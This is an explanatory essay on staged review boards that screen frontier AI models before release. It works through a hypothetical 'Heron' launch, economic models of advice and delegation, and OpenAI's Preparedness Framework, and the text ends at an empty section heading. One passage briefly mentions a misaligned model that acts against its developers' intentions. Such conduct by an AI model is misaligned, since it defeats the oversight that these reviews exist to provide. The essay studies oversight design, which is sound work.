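# Staged review boards before frontier AI deployment, and whether a first screening changes the decision

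## What a staged review is, and how to tell whether it changed a decision

In a staged review, a small group examines a proposal and reports its finding to a more senior group or person, who then decides. Drug regulators and research funders have worked this way for decades. Some companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) now do something similar before they release a new model. An internal safety group reviews the model first, and then executives or a committee of the board of directors decide whether to release it.

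Staged review is part of a wider set of voluntary promises by AI companies. In September 2023 companies began to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what they would do if they found any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve of these policies, all of which include a passage on who is accountable for carrying them out. A first review by a safety group may still not change the decision, because the people who argue for a release tend to be senior and well informed, with a launch date to meet, and they may persuade the deciders whatever the safety group found.

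### One release, step by step

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron, and the head of its coding products wants to sell access to it from 1 June. She is the *sponsor*, the person or team who proposes a deployment and argues for it. *Deployment* means making a model available for use. Heron has already been deployed once, since the company's own engineers have used it to write code since March. That was an *internal deployment*, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The June launch would be an *external deployment*, to customers or the public.

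The company's *referral rule* determines which proposals must go to a first review. Heron falls under the rule because it crossed a *capability threshold*, a preset level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or review. In tests, it broke into practice computer networks more often than the company's cyberattack limit allows.

The proposal goes first to the *preliminary body*, a small group that here consists of six employees with no part in the launch. They read the test results, a report from outside testers and a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Heron's safety case has four steps. The model can write working attack code; a filter blocks requests for it; outside testers spent two weeks trying to get past the filter and rarely succeeded; therefore the company can safely sell access. The six accept the first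 two steps but not the third, because the testers tried an older version of the filter. They recommend holding the launch until the testers have tried the final version, and selling at first only to customers whose identity the company has checked.

Their finding goes to the *deciding body*, the person, executive group or board that makes the final decision. It can approve, delay, attach conditions or refuse. At this company it consists of three executives, and the sponsor tells them that a competitor will launch the same week. They keep the 1 June date, adopt the identity check and skip the repeat test. Skipping the test is an *override*, a final decision that goes against the preliminary body's finding.

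The executives could do this because the company uses *advisory screening*, a first review whose finding the deciding body may reject. Under *binding screening*, the six could have stopped the launch or attached their conditions without the executives' consent. Either kind of screening can end in a *false approval*, the release of an unsafe system, or a *false rejection*, the blocking of a safe one. The company has made a false approval if criminals get past the filter in July, but refusing the launch would have been a false rejection if the filter was sound.

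### The choices that make one review unlike another

How freely members of the first body can speak depends a lot on who they are and who appointed them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, compare boards of employees with boards of outsiders under contract. Employees know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can dissolve their group, and a member who argues for an unwelcome measure has little protection. Outsiders are harder to pressure but slower to find out what is going on. They favour a board that picks its own later members, since a company that keeps filling the seats can steer the board over time. They also hold that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Most of the boards they looked at had ten to twenty members. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a smaller board of four of its own officers, including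 the general counsel.

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, have proposed a two-stage review for internal deployment. A team of staff would test the model, limit access to it and write a report. A higher board, preferably of outside experts, would then use that report to decide whether employees may use the model at all. The board could consult other experts if it was unsure, but it would rely mostly on the testing team's account of the model.

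A referral rule can let many models skip review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of gaps in the field, notes that some companies treat a capability threshold as a bar on release, while others treat it as one of a series of levels that call for particular safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin, an allowance for tests that understate what a model can do. Without a margin, a model that scores just under the threshold may never reach the first review body. G42 also presumes that its model is below the threshold if it does worse on public tests than an outside model that evaluators have already placed below it.

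Other organisations use different rules to decide what gets reviewed. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science and found eight whose organisations had a working review board. Both finance boards reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. One health board reviewed only what developers asked it to look at. That rule works for conscientious developers but misses those whose work most needs review.

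The developer writes the safety case, a method that comes from mature engineering fields where people know most of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases are less valuable when risks are numerous or hard to model, and that they may create a false sense of safety. Schuett and colleagues add that a company may, intentionally or not, withhold information, deliver it late or bury it in long documents. They advise boards to gather some information themselves, from employees they trust and from internal auditors.

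Whether the sponsor may speak to the deciding body matters as much as what the documents contain. Under Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel are told when a model crosses a threshold. The vice president is responsible for the team that built the model, so the sponsor's side learns of this early and directly. Senior leadership then reviews the evaluation of the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon scored 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. The policy lists several reviewers, but the assessors found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to challenge management.

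A board's voting rule affects how much disagreement gets recorded. Of the eight boards in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues, one decided by majority, one by unanimous vote, one through its co-chairs and two by consensus; the other three had no power to decide. Approval by consensus hides one member's doubts unless somebody writes them down. An executive who is told "release, by four votes to two" gets different advice from one who is told only "release". Who may read the minutes is a separate choice. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on Facebook and Instagram posts, circulates minutes to its members within a week and does not publish them.

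The last question is whether the board's finding binds the company. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An outside board can have a contract with the company, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is then liability for breach. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and its powers concern content moderation. Yet five of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe could make go/no-go decisions. These observations are compatible because a company can bind itself through its own procedures and later change them.

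Some first-stage bodies have power because they choose which issues reach the final decision-maker. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, one centre brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, and a working group determines which of those issues to raise. The board or its risk committee makes the final decision, but in practice it rules only on the issues the working group brings to it.

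### Why agreement proves little

Suppose the company behind Heron announces that its executives followed the first body's finding in 19 of the last 20 cases. The body may well be influential. For example, the executives may have leaned towards release each time, then changed their minds in six cases after reading the finding.

But the same 19 could occur even if the first body had no influence, because the executives and the six reviewers read the same test report. If a model fails its tests badly, anyone who sees the results will want to hold it back. The executives would have done so based on the summary page alone, and the first body's review would not have changed the decision.

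Executives may also influence the reviewers. Reviewers who have noticed that executives never accept a delay of more than two weeks may start asking for two weeks, even when they think a longer one is needed. They have some reason to do this, since Schuett and colleagues point out that an internal board cannot enforce its decisions and depends on good relations with management or the directors for its influence. This is a conjecture about motive, and a tally of votes can neither confirm it nor rule it out, because a board that adjusted every recommendation this way would see all of them accepted.

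Sponsors also adapt before anybody votes. A sponsor who knows that the six always ask about the final version of a filter will have the testers try it before she submits. One who expects a refusal may drop the project. In both cases the first body has done what its designers hoped, but its files contain only an easy approval or nothing at all. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues describe review a project at several points during development and send comments back to the developers each time, so much of any effect they have comes before the final decision.

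Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may also adapt by assessing risks less thoroughly, counting on the board to do it. The board could then report catching many faults, including some that the developers would have caught themselves without it.

Overrides are no easier to interpret than agreements. In the Heron case, the executives rejected the repeat test but adopted the identity check, so counting the case as one override leaves out the safeguard they adopted. If a first body learns to ask for two safeguards in order to get one, its record will show overrides even when it gets the safeguard it wanted.

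Organisations that run such boards have mostly not worked out how to tell whether a review changed a decision. Nearly all the interviewees with a board struggled to say what success would look like. The measures they named were the number of approvals, the number of reviews, the tools on a register, overdue findings, issues caught before deployment, and the absence of public failures. Only the number of issues caught comes close to measuring the effect on decisions, and interpreting it requires knowing whether the developers would have found the same faults themselves. The sample is small, and six of the eight boards were in health and finance, so it provides little evidence about frontier AI companies in particular. One interviewee said staff who do this work are among the first to lose their jobs, because prevention does not show up in performance figures.

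### Four effects, and the comparison each one needs

Outside observers can see four possible outcomes for a release that has gone through a staged review. Each outcome needs its own comparison before anyone can credit it to the first review body.

| Effect on the proposal | Compare it with | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The decision the same deciding body would have made on the same evidence without the finding | The test results alone may have been enough; the sponsor may already have lost interest |
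| Delayed | The launch date in the sponsor's plan before referral, and the usual slippage of launches that skipped the review | Ordinary engineering delays; sponsors who expect a review and pad the schedule |
| Made conditional | The safeguards in the sponsor's first version, and those that company policy required anyway | Sponsors who hold back a safeguard so as to concede it later; conditions that nobody checks after launch |
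| Unchanged | The finding itself, and earlier drafts of the proposal | A favourable finding, an override and a proposal the sponsor repaired in advance all end in the same launch |

Stopped releases are the hardest to assess, because the executives never made the decision they would have made without the first body's finding. One way to find out what they would have decided is to have them write down a provisional decision, based on the test results and the safety case, before they read the finding. Any change between the provisional and final decisions is a fair estimate of the finding's effect, but probably a low one, because people tend to stand by what they have put in writing.

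A cleaner method would send some proposals, chosen at random, straight to the executives and compare their outcomes with those of screened proposals. Few companies would randomly skip a safety review for a model that might help with a cyberattack, and even a busy developer makes too few major releases in a year for the averages to mean much. Researchers can run the experiment with mock committees, though their members have nothing at stake. Comparing a company's releases before and after it set up the first review board is easier, but models, competitors and laws change over the same years and could also affect decisions.

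None of these methods detects repairs and withdrawals made before submission. Detecting them requires dated drafts of the proposal, logs showing when the sponsor ordered each test, and a register that lists projects when they begin. One health board in the interviews already counts registered tools. If projects were registered early enough, the number that never reached review would give a rough upper limit on how many sponsors the board had deterred.

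A changed decision may also be a worse one, and false approvals are easier to detect than false rejections. A false approval can come to light when people who use the model get hurt or report a flaw, but a rejected model has no record of use from which to judge whether it was harmless. The closest substitute is the record of a similar model that a competitor released, though with different safeguards and customers.

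Most of the information needed for these comparisons is internal to the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies have become more open about external releases in recent years but disclose far less about how they decide on internal ones, where some researchers suspect that governance is largely absent. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the summary need not include what a preliminary body recommended or whether the deciding body followed the recommendation.

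## What theory predicts about advisory and binding screening

Economists and political scientists have built simple theoretical models of organisations that decide in stages. These models can be used to work out what a first review would do under stated assumptions, even without a company's internal records. Some deal with honest error, where everyone wants the same outcome but people misjudge the evidence. Others deal with conflicting interests, where the adviser knows the facts but wants a different decision from the boss. A company about to release a frontier AI model faces both problems.

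### Honest errors, with one approval or two

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) model an organisation whose reviewers sometimes make honest mistakes in telling good projects from bad ones. Each reviewer reports only a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at both of two levels, with a polyarchy, in which either of two reviewers can approve it. Binding screening is a hierarchy in this sense, because a proposal that fails the first review goes no further.

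Suppose sponsors at an AI company propose 100 releases, of which 80 are safe and 20 unsafe. The figures here and in the examples below are invented. If one review body approves 90% of the safe proposals and 30% of the unsafe ones, the company releases 72 safe models and 6 unsafe ones on average. If a second body with the same accuracy and independent errors must also approve, a safe proposal passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The company then releases 64.8 safe models and 1.8 unsafe ones on average.

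The extra approval has prevented 4.2 false approvals and caused 7.2 false rejections. It is worthwhile if the *harm weight*, meaning the harm from one unsafe release divided by the benefit from one safe release, is above 7.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.7. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same condition by considering the proposals on which two reviewers disagree, which here would be 14.4 safe ones and 8.4 unsafe ones. If releasing all of these would do more harm than good, the company should require two approvals.

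Most people who worry about frontier models would put the harm weight far above 1.7. If reviews cost nothing, the best number of successive approvals is three at a harm weight of 10 and five at 100. At 100, a company that requires only one or two approvals would do better to release nothing. Five approvals let through about 47 of the 80 safe models, and one unsafe model in roughly every 2,000 proposals. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that the best number of levels rises as the mix of proposals gets worse and falls as each review gets more expensive.

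Sah and Stiglitz also consider committees, in which every member reviews every proposal and a proposal passes if enough members approve it. A committee of three equally accurate members who decide by majority would release 77.8 safe models and 4.3 unsafe ones, which is better than the single body on both counts. The committee needs 300 individual reviews, while the two-stage hierarchy needs 178 because its second level reviews only the 78 proposals that pass the first. But a hierarchy is slower, because one review has to finish before the next begins, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are moving. A later note on their work, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies usually perform worse than some other arrangement of the same people.

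### When the executives may overrule

Suppose the company keeps both bodies but makes the preliminary one advisory. An unsafe proposal can now reach the public in two ways. The preliminary body and the executives may both miss the problem, which happens with 9% of unsafe proposals. Or the preliminary body may flag the proposal, as it does with 70% of unsafe ones, and the executives may approve it anyway, with probability *r*. The number of unsafe releases is then 20 × (0.09 + 0.7*r*).

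| Chance *r* that executives approve a flagged unsafe proposal | Unsafe releases per 100 proposals | Against a single body (6 unsafe releases) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | Same as binding screening |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | About half |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | No gain |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | Worse |

At *r* = 0.3, the executives approve unsafe proposals equally often with and without a flag, so the flag has no effect. Above 0.3, a flag makes release more likely. This seemingly perverse effect could occur if a flag prompts the sponsor to prepare a polished rebuttal and nobody from the preliminary body is present to answer it.

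Executives may also overrule false alarms. Under binding screening, the preliminary body's refusal of 8 safe models is final. Suppose the executives release half of those 8, with *r* still at 0.1. They then release 68.8 safe models and 3.2 unsafe ones in total, which is 4 more safe models and 1.4 more unsafe ones than under binding screening. On these numbers, advisory screening is the best of the three designs when the harm weight is between about 1.1 and 2.9. Above that range binding screening is best, and below it having no first review is best.

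The case for letting executives overrule flags therefore depends on whether they can tell false alarms from real ones, which an override rate does not show. The executives in this example override 5.4 of the 22 flagged proposals, or about a quarter. Executives who overrode a random quarter of the flags would have almost the same override rate but would release 5.3 unsafe models instead of 3.2. The same caution applies to override rates in drug regulation, where outsiders can count them.

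### The same finding in the hands of different executives

Sah and Stiglitz take the reviewers' approval rates as given, but an executive might instead combine her own judgement with the preliminary body's finding as well as she can. Suppose she is as accurate as the preliminary body and judges independently of it. Her decision is easy when they agree. Among the proposals on which they disagree, there are 7.2 safe models for every 4.2 unsafe ones, whichever of them favours release.

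If the decision-maker's harm weight is above 1.7, she refuses every disputed proposal, although she is free to approve them. The result is 64.8 safe releases and 1.8 unsafe ones, the same as under binding screening. If her harm weight is below 1.7, she approves every disputed proposal, including those she doubted herself. This is a polyarchy, and it produces 79.2 safe releases and 10.2 unsafe ones. Acting alone, she would have released only 6 unsafe models, because she would have stopped the ones she doubted. An accurate and honest preliminary body has made her less careful by giving her a reason to set her doubts aside.

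If everyone agrees on a harm weight above 1.7, and the executives use the finding well, it makes no difference whether the first review is advisory or binding. If everyone agrees on a lower weight, advisory screening is better, because a binding refusal would block disputed proposals that are, on balance, worth releasing. Binding power helps when the people who set up the review put the harm weight above 1.7 and the executives put it below. Competition is an obvious reason for such a gap, since executives who expect a rival to launch first will see every false rejection as a bigger loss.

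A first review can also make release possible. An executive with a harm weight of 20 would release nothing on her own judgement, because the harm from 6 unsafe releases would outweigh the benefit of 72 safe ones. With a second independent approval, she can release 64.8 safe models and 1.8 unsafe ones, so the benefit outweighs the harm.

### When both bodies make the same mistake

All these gains depend on the executives' errors being independent of the preliminary body's. If the executives copy the preliminary body's verdict, the company is back to 72 safe and 6 unsafe releases. If they copy it half the time and judge for themselves the other half, the company gets 68.4 safe and 3.9 unsafe releases.

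Sah and Stiglitz (1988) argue that reviewers need not adjust to one another. They show that a committee member who is right more often than not about both good and bad projects should follow her own evidence, whatever the others do. But their proof compares following the evidence only with voting against it. It does not cover a member who approves everything without reading, which a busy executive is much more likely to do than vote against her own evidence.

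Two bodies that judge conscientiously can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same flawed evidence, and this is harder to spot than copying. Suppose that 4 of the 20 unsafe models look clean in the company's tests, perhaps because the tests do not cover the danger, and both bodies approve them. Each body also independently approves 12.5% of the other 16, which keeps its overall approval rate for unsafe models at 30%. Two binding stages then release 4.25 unsafe models on average, instead of the 1.8 expected if all their errors were independent. A third stage lowers the average to about 4.03, and further stages cannot bring it below 4. Sah and Stiglitz found that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, can screen perfectly, with cost as the only obstacle, but that result does not hold when all the reviewers miss the same dangers.

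A company is especially exposed to this problem if its deciding body relies mostly on the preliminary body's account, as the higher board would in the design by Stix and colleagues. A weaker reviewer with separate evidence could prevent more unsafe releases than an equally good one who reads the same report. If the second body ran its own tests and approved half of all unsafe models, with errors independent of the first body's, the company would release 3 unsafe models, fewer than the 4.25 above.

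Two more of Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions fail in a company. Reviewers in their models send only a yes or a no, whereas a safety team can send a long report with conditions, which should make real advice more useful than the models suggest. The models also hold the mix of projects fixed, though Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that it responds to the chances of approval. If strict review led sponsors to withdraw or repair half the unsafe proposals in advance, the two independent binding stages would release 0.9 unsafe models instead of 1.8.

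### Advice from someone who wants a different outcome

Reviewers who know they care more about harm than the executives do have a reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a decider can learn from an expert in that position. Their expert knows something the decider does not and sends the decider a message. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* because it is free to send and nobody can check it. The decider then chooses an action that affects them both.

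In a simple example, the safeguards on an AI model range in strictness from 0 (open access for everyone) to 1 (no release). Each model has a level of strictness that is right by the executives' own standards. The preliminary body learns that level, while the executives know only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The executives' loss is the square of the distance between the level they choose and the right one, so large errors matter much more than small ones. The body has the same kind of loss but always wants safeguards to be stricter than the executives do by a small fixed amount, called its *bias*. Without advice, the executives do best to choose 0.5, and their expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

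With a bias of 0.1, the body prefers a strictness of 0.6 when the right figure is 0.5. If the executives believed whatever figure it reported, it would report 0.6. The executives would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the body a reason to add more, so they cannot believe any exact figure it reports.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the body says only "light" when the right figure is below 0.3 and "heavy" when it is above. The executives choose 0.15 if they hear "light" and 0.65 if they hear "heavy", the middle of each range. When the right figure is exactly 0.3, the body would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two choices. Below 0.3 it prefers the lighter choice and above 0.3 the heavier one, so it has no reason to lie. The executives' expected loss falls to 0.031.

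This body can send at most two distinct messages. For the messages to be believable, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, each range must be 0.4 wider than the last, and three such ranges do not fit on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.3, even two do not fit, so the advice conveys no information and the loss stays at 0.083. Crawford and Sobel proved in general that advice divides the scale into ranges, and that it becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such ranges always exist, and the theorem still holds.

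MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe two extreme cases. An expert who wants the same thing as the decider can report everything and be believed, but the expert's advice is worthless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The model may explain why a safety team's findings can shrink to a few stock phrases, such as "no objection" and "serious concerns". It also applies to the sponsor, whose bias is in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, a decider could choose either of two options that paid the expert, or an outside option that did not. When the decider knew that the expert favoured one of the two, the decider partly discounted a recommendation for it and was more likely to choose the outside option.

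The experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed that advice gets less informative as interests diverge, but participants' messages revealed more of the truth than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

Safety findings also differ from cheap talk because many of them can be checked. A test log shows how often a model broke into a practice network, and falsifying it would be a serious matter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theoretical models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, executives who know that a test took place but do not see its result can assume that the result was bad. This works only if they know which tests the company ran. They could learn this from a list of planned tests, fixed before anybody sees a result.

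Two extensions of the model bear on how a company should arrange its advice. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's report may become less informative when the decision-maker has another source of information. A separate briefing for executives may therefore reduce what they learn from the preliminary body. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the expert chooses how much to find out, and finding out more takes effort or money. The expert then studies the question in less detail instead of hiding detail already found, and a company could mistake the lack of findings for a lack of problems.

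The other extension gives advisers more influence. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) studies decisions with many possible actions and a great deal of uncertainty. In that setting the expert can obtain exactly the outcome she would choose if she had full authority, because the decider cannot easily correct for her bias. An executive who is told to wait four weeks can wait three instead. But if the recommendation is a particular combination of filters, access limits and monitoring, she may not know whether a slightly different combination is safe, so following the advice exactly may be her best choice. By this argument, an advisory body has the most influence when its recommendations are specific and technical, and the least when they only set a date.

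### Handing over the decision

If biased advice loses so much information, the executives could let the expert decide instead. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two options. An expert with full authority has nobody to mislead, so she uses all her information. Her decision differs from the one the executives would choose with the same information by exactly her bias, so their loss is the bias squared.

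| Bias of the preliminary body | Executives decide without advice | Executives decide with advice | Preliminary body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.1, the executives' expected loss, by their own standards, is about a third as large if they let the body decide as it is if they take its advice and decide themselves. Delegation is still better at 0.27, where advice has become useless, but at 0.3 it is worse than deciding alone. Dessein shows more generally that the decider should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty.

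He also finds cases, including the example with a bias of 0.3, in which the best choice is to delegate to an intermediary. If a third party with a bias of 0.15 listens to the preliminary body and makes the decision, the gap between their biases is small enough for a two-word report to be believable. The executives' loss is then 0.066, lower than any of the three figures in the bottom row. In a company, the intermediary could be a board committee whose views on risk fall between those of the safety staff and those of the executives.

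Dessein shows that keeping a veto typically leaves the decider worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An executive group holds such a veto if it lets the preliminary body decide but can strike down its decisions. A body that expects a veto has a reason to propose what will get past it, and the executives then lose some of the knowledge they delegated to obtain.

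The table measures everything by the executives' preferences, and "bias" means only distance from them. If the public shares the preliminary body's preferences instead, the ranking changes. At a bias of 0.3, the public's expected loss is 0.173 when the executives decide and zero when the body does. The squared loss also treats safeguards that are too strict or too lax by the same amount as equally bad, which few people would accept for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

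Delegation works in these models because the decider cannot take it back. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) made the related point that a hierarchy can imitate a decentralised organisation only if it firmly commits not to intervene, since people with the right to intervene will feel obliged to do so. Executives who can rewrite the company's procedures keep that right, and a preliminary body that expects them to use it may act like an adviser even when its charter makes its findings binding.

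### Why a legislature may tie its own hands

Legislatures face a version of this problem when they send bills to specialist committees, whose members often want something different from the full chamber. Some legislatures then restrict the chamber's power to amend what the committee sends back. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision Making and Standing Committees*, give a reason why a majority might agree to this. Under an *open rule* the chamber can amend the committee's bill freely, while under a *closed rule* it must accept the bill or reject it and keep the existing law. The closed rule lets the committee pull the result towards its own preferences, which gives its members a reason to learn the subject. If the committee's aims are not too far from the chamber's, the chamber gains more from the committee's knowledge than it loses from the committee's bias.

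In the safeguards example, suppose the preliminary body has a bias of 0.1 and finding the right figure takes effort worth 0.06 on the same scale as its losses. If the executives can amend its recommendation, the body gains only about 0.05 from doing the study, because they will hear only "light" or "heavy". It therefore skips the study, and the executives are left with a loss of 0.083. If they must accept the body's package or cancel the release, the body gains 0.083 from the study and carries it out. The executives then accept the package unless the right figure is within 0.1 of no release, and their loss falls to about 0.010.

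The executives in the Heron case worked under an open rule, which let them adopt the identity check and drop the repeat test. A closed rule would have made them choose between accepting both conditions and not launching on 1 June. That would have helped the reviewers only because the alternative was no launch. If rejecting the package had meant launching on the sponsor's terms, the executives could have rejected it without losing anything.

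Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the closed rule, which gives the decider an all-or-nothing choice, serves the decider better than free amendment when the experts need a reason to do the work. Dessein finds that a veto, also an all-or-nothing choice, serves the decider worse than full delegation to the experts when their interests differ only modestly from the decider's. The results do not conflict, because they compare the all-or-nothing choice with different alternatives.

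The comparison with legislatures is imperfect because members of a legislative committee have their own votes in the chamber and the leadership cannot simply dismiss them. The executives of an AI company appoint the preliminary body, pay its members and set its rules. Model testers also have salaries and professional pride, so they may do the work even if the executives ignore part of it. The incentive argument is therefore weaker for a full-time safety team than for a committee of volunteers with other jobs.

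### Winning over a group, one member at a time

Most of these models have a single decider, but at many companies a group decides, and the sponsor can choose whom to talk to first. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies a sponsor who needs a certain number of votes and controls who gets the detailed evidence. The sponsor creates what the paper calls a persuasion cascade by giving the evidence only to key members, whose approval then sways the others.

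Suppose two executives must both approve a release. Each gains 1 if it turns out well for her own division and loses 2 if it turns out badly, so she approves only if she is more than two-thirds confident that it will turn out well. Each starts out 60% confident, so without further evidence both would refuse. Their interests overlap, so a release that is good for one division has an 80% chance of being good for the other. The sponsor has evidence that would settle the question for anyone who reads it.

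If the sponsor shows the evidence to both executives, both approve with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If she shows it only to the head of sales, he approves 60% of the time. When he does, the head of research sees that a colleague with similar interests approved after studying the evidence. Her confidence rises to 80%, and she approves without reading it. This raises the sponsor's chances from 48% to 60%, and in 12 cases out of 100 the head of research approves something she would have refused had she seen the evidence.

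The cascade depends on how alike the members are. If the overlap were 65% instead of 80%, the head of sales's approval would leave the head of research just short of two-thirds, and she would still refuse. This fits one of Caillaud and Tirole's main results, that a sponsor benefits when the members' interests are closely aligned with one another. The sponsor also has to choose carefully whom to persuade first, because an executive who approves everything is easy to win over, but the others learn nothing from his approval.

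Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) reach a related conclusion about advice in general. Expert information helps a single decider choose better, but when there are several deciders, their responses to one another can reverse the gain.

In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor controls the evidence, and an independent preliminary body can take that control away. If that body sends its full finding directly to every executive, the head of research sees the evidence herself and the sponsor's chances drop back to 48%. The sponsor keeps most of her advantage if the finding reaches the group through her, or through one executive who summarises it.

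The sponsor can also start the cascade inside the preliminary body, whose approval is the kind of endorsement a busy executive will accept instead of reading the file. Reviewers who worked with the sponsor's team during development may already partly agree with the sponsor. Committee experiments test how far people follow a member who was persuaded early, but a sponsor seldom lobbies the participants in private before the meeting, which is how the sponsor in Caillaud and Tirole's model wins votes.

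## OpenAI: a staff group advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's staged review in enough detail to show who sees the evidence, who makes a finding and who may set it aside. It is the second version of a policy first issued in 2023. It covers AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The framework aims to prevent *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

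The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reviews first. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, oversees those decisions. Because one person decides, a sponsor does not need the chain of endorsements that Caillaud and Tirole describe. She needs to persuade that person, and it helps if she has already persuaded the SAG.

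### From test results to a recommendation

The framework applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not already dealt with in an earlier review. It covers every frontier model meant for customers. It also covers any *agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that is a large advance on earlier systems, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures. In unclear cases the SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework applies, one of the few questions it settles without sending a recommendation to executives. OpenAI does not specify who makes the initial decision, so an update that its developers consider plainly outside the framework could be released without anyone consulting the SAG.

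Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

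Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff use the most capable settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them after release. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, with notes on anything that should affect how the group interprets them.

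The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or that it has not and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a *deep dive*, such as attacks by expert testers, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organisation. Being able to request new evidence makes it less likely that the SAG and the executives will rely on the same flawed test report. The SAG may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but neither step is required.

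If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the risk that remains and the known gaps in the evidence. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a *misaligned* model, one that causes harm by acting on its own against its developers' intentions. After reading the report, the SAG can say it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment.

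An unfavourable finding comes with a list of what would make the release acceptable, and OpenAI asks the SAG to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The theory of advice gives this approach some support. Aybas and Callander's argument implies that executives find it harder to scale back a specific technical recommendation than a bare request for delay. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a group gives more informative advice when its preferences are closer to the executives'. But a group told to minimise disruption may not ask for a delay when it otherwise would have.

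OpenAI's process formally accounts for the argument that a competitor will launch anyway. When the SAG judges safeguards, it considers other developers' models that have already crossed the same threshold, because they raise the risk that exists regardless of what OpenAI does. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A sponsor could make the same argument informally under any system, but here she would have to make it publicly and with evidence.

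### Who may set the advice aside

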